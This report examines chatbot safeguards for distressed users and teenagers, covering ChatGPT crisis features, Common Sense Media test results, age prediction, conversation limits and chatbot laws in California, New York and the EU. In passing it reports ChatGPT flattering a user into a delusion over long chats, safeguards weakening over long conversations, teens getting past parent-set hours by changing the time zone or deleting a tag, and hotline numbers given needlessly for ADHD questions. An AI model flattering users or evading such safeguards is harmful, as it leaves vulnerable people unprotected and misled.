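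Few users may know about ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. A producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT replied that she might be "thinking of another app". OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available by voice and had "good adoption", but gave no figures. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, said that people in her support groups wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. That fits the research on how badly calm people predict their behaviour in distress. OpenAI could ask every adult to name a contact at sign-up, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact, and let them decline. But the psychologist Jennifer Lockman warned that people who are seriously thinking about suicide often believe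 they are a burden and may not want anyone to know.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts, but Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* found them unreliable. The organisation, which reviews technology for families, ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT between July and September 2026. In one test, adults posing as teenagers used more than a dozen newly linked accounts to disclose suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders, for up to an hour at a time. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of these had been linked for that long. Accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four alerts, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure.

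Common Sense Media also compared replies before and after OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Three child psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. The share of replies to these prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The new settings may not have caused these changes, because the underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one. A teenager who gets hotline numbers in reply to questions about concentration may stop reading them.

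All of these measures require a company to scan intimate conversations. OpenAI now keeps "safety summaries", short notes on warning signs from earlier chats, so that ChatGPT can recognise a risk that spans several conversations. It says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Users lose more privacy if a company also uses these conversations for other purposes. Common Sense Media found that memory and personalised marketing were on by default when it created its teenage accounts. A company that scans for distress could reassure people by promising not to use what it finds for advertising.

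### Very long conversations

OpenAI also uses safety summaries to help keep its safeguards from weakening over a long conversation. The company reported in May 2026 that its updates had improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave no starting rate, so safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60% of replies, or from 60% to 90%.

Other measures, such as reminders to take a break, act on the user. ChatGPT may suggest a break to adults after extended use, and it reminds teenagers to take one after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Common Sense Media sent nearly 2,000 prompts from teenage accounts and saw two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions that testers split across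 several chats. Even a reliable reminder is only a warning, and a person who believes they have made a historic discovery is unlikely to stop because of it.

A fixed limit on conversation length doesn't depend on the user's judgment. In February 2023 Microsoft capped its Bing chatbot at 5 questions per session and 50 a day after long sessions had produced strange and hostile replies. It began raising the caps within days because users wanted longer conversations. Such a limit would have forced Allan Brooks to keep starting new conversations during his three weeks with ChatGPT. But it would also interrupt someone editing a thesis, and could cut off a frightened person who has nobody else to talk to at night.

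A less disruptive option would be to have a second model that hasn't been flattering the user read a summary of any very long conversation and step in if the claims have lost touch with reality. Gemini did roughly this by accident when Brooks described his discovery to it. Companies would need to test the idea, since a second model may also go along with a delusion if it reads too much of the original chat.

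### Different settings for teenagers

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company applies extra protections to anyone who gives their age as 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. These include limits on harmful content and a rule that ChatGPT should not imply it has feelings. Parents can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reported that at the end of October OpenAI also announced it would cut practical information about weapons for under-18s.

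Some of these protections are easier to bypass than others. Common Sense Media found that a teenager can escape Quiet Hours only by changing the device's time zone, but can leave the parent-set Study Hours by deleting a tag from the message. ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay that testers explicitly asked for, but still told them about its favourite colour and what it was "especially into". Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it for now.

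Any system of age settings will treat some adults as teenagers and some teenagers as adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a system that estimates users' ages, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* then described adults who were put in the teenage version. Some had to submit an official ID or a video selfie to get out. Common Sense Media sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning middle school and puberty. ChatGPT never switched them to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged their age in its reply. A company could reduce the harm from both mistakes by giving adults the protections that restrict them little, such as better crisis replies, so that less depends on guessing someone's age.

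Other companies keep minors out of some or all of their products. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, which removed the hazard but also took away something some lonely teenagers valued. Anthropic closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Strong crisis features don't make a chatbot accurate. Common Sense Media (2026) praised Claude for continuing to address a simulated crisis when testers tried to change the subject, but found that it could state wrong information confidently.

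### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. As enacted, California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break. It must also take measures against sexually explicit content for minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that operators must disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law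 firm ZwillGen.

Much may depend on how a court interprets the word "knows". If a chatbot treats a user as a 13-year-old while the company's records list the user as 19, the court may have to decide whether the company knew the user's age.

New York's law requiring reminders every three hours that a chatbot is not human has applied since 5 November 2025. Under New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), users of any age must also see the notice at the start of an interaction, though this is required no more than once a day. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Users can't sue under this law, but the state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in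 Effect*. The law excludes systems that people use primarily for research, technical help or efficiency, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The provider of a general chatbot could argue that this exempts it, even though many people also confide in the chatbot.

The European Union postponed parts of its AI Act in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people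 who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 would help a recruiter who reviews an AI's ranking of candidates, but not a tenant who asks a chatbot about a deadline.

The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the delay did not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, so that duty has applied since August 2026. It does not apply when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, so common knowledge excuses the company here too. The AI literacy provision, in force since February 2025, originally required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but it did not cover their customers. The Omnibus changed that provision as well, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

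| Rule | Notices it requires | Design or conduct it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | AI disclosure, break reminders for known minors, crisis referral | Preventing suicide and self-harm content, limiting sexual content for minors | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 |
| New York companion law | "Not a human" notice, crisis referral | Detecting suicidal thoughts | In force |
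| EU AI Act, telling users they face AI | AI disclosure | None | In force |
| EU AI Act, automation bias | Information for overseers | High-risk systems that people can oversee properly | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, AI literacy | None | Staff knowledge of AI | In force since 2025, amended in 2026 |

The notices mostly state that a chatbot is AI. Most people already know this, and the reminder may not help distressed users. The design duties concern suicide, sexual content and high-risk systems. None of these rules requires a chatbot to give the correct appeal deadline. The New York State Senate bill *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) proposed to go further for minors by prohibiting unsafe chatbot features.

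### Testing on people who are not at their best

U.S. rules for child-resistant packaging are a useful model because they don't depend on parents always locking the cupboard. In tests, at least 80% of children aged about four must fail to open the package, even after a demonstration, and at least 90% of a panel of older adults must be able to open it. A chatbot company could likewise report both how often users follow wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

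Suppose a company compares two designs by how often users act on a wrong answer. It would also need to test people in the state they are in when they use the product.

| Users | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 10% | 15% |
| Hurried or tired | 50% | 20% |
| All, if 30% are hurried or tired | 22% | 16.5% |

A company that tested only attentive volunteers would choose design A and cause more harm. To avoid that, it could give some volunteers a tight time limit, test others at the end of a long session, and plant known errors in the answers, then correct them afterwards. Small tests would usually miss rare problems. The US Food and Drug Administration suggests that manufacturers include at least 15 people from each group of users when they test whether a medical device is safe to use. A test of 15 people has a 96% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in five,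 but only a 14% chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred. A 95% chance of revealing the rarer problem takes about 300 people.

Upset users are harder to study ethically. Common Sense Media had adults follow scripts, which shows how the chatbot responds but not what a real teenager would do next. OpenAI's and Anthropic's measurements have the same limit because they cover the model's replies, not the user's decisions. After a real crisis, a company could ask users, with their consent, whether they contacted anyone.

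Public reporting is due to expand in 2027. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report that year, according to Constantin. From 1 July, California will require operators to report their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The number of referrals is a poor measure of protection, because a chatbot that gives a hotline number to everyone who asks about ADHD would report a high total.

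Companies could learn more from the errors they discover after release. If OpenAI found that ChatGPT had been giving the wrong appeal deadline for one state, it could look up who had received it, tell them, and ask whether they had acted on it. Carmakers do something similar when they recall a faulty part. The company would have to search stored conversations, which some users would dislike, and it would miss any that users had deleted. But a correction that arrived within the 10 days would give the tenant a chance to appeal, even if the tenant had never thought to check the deadline.
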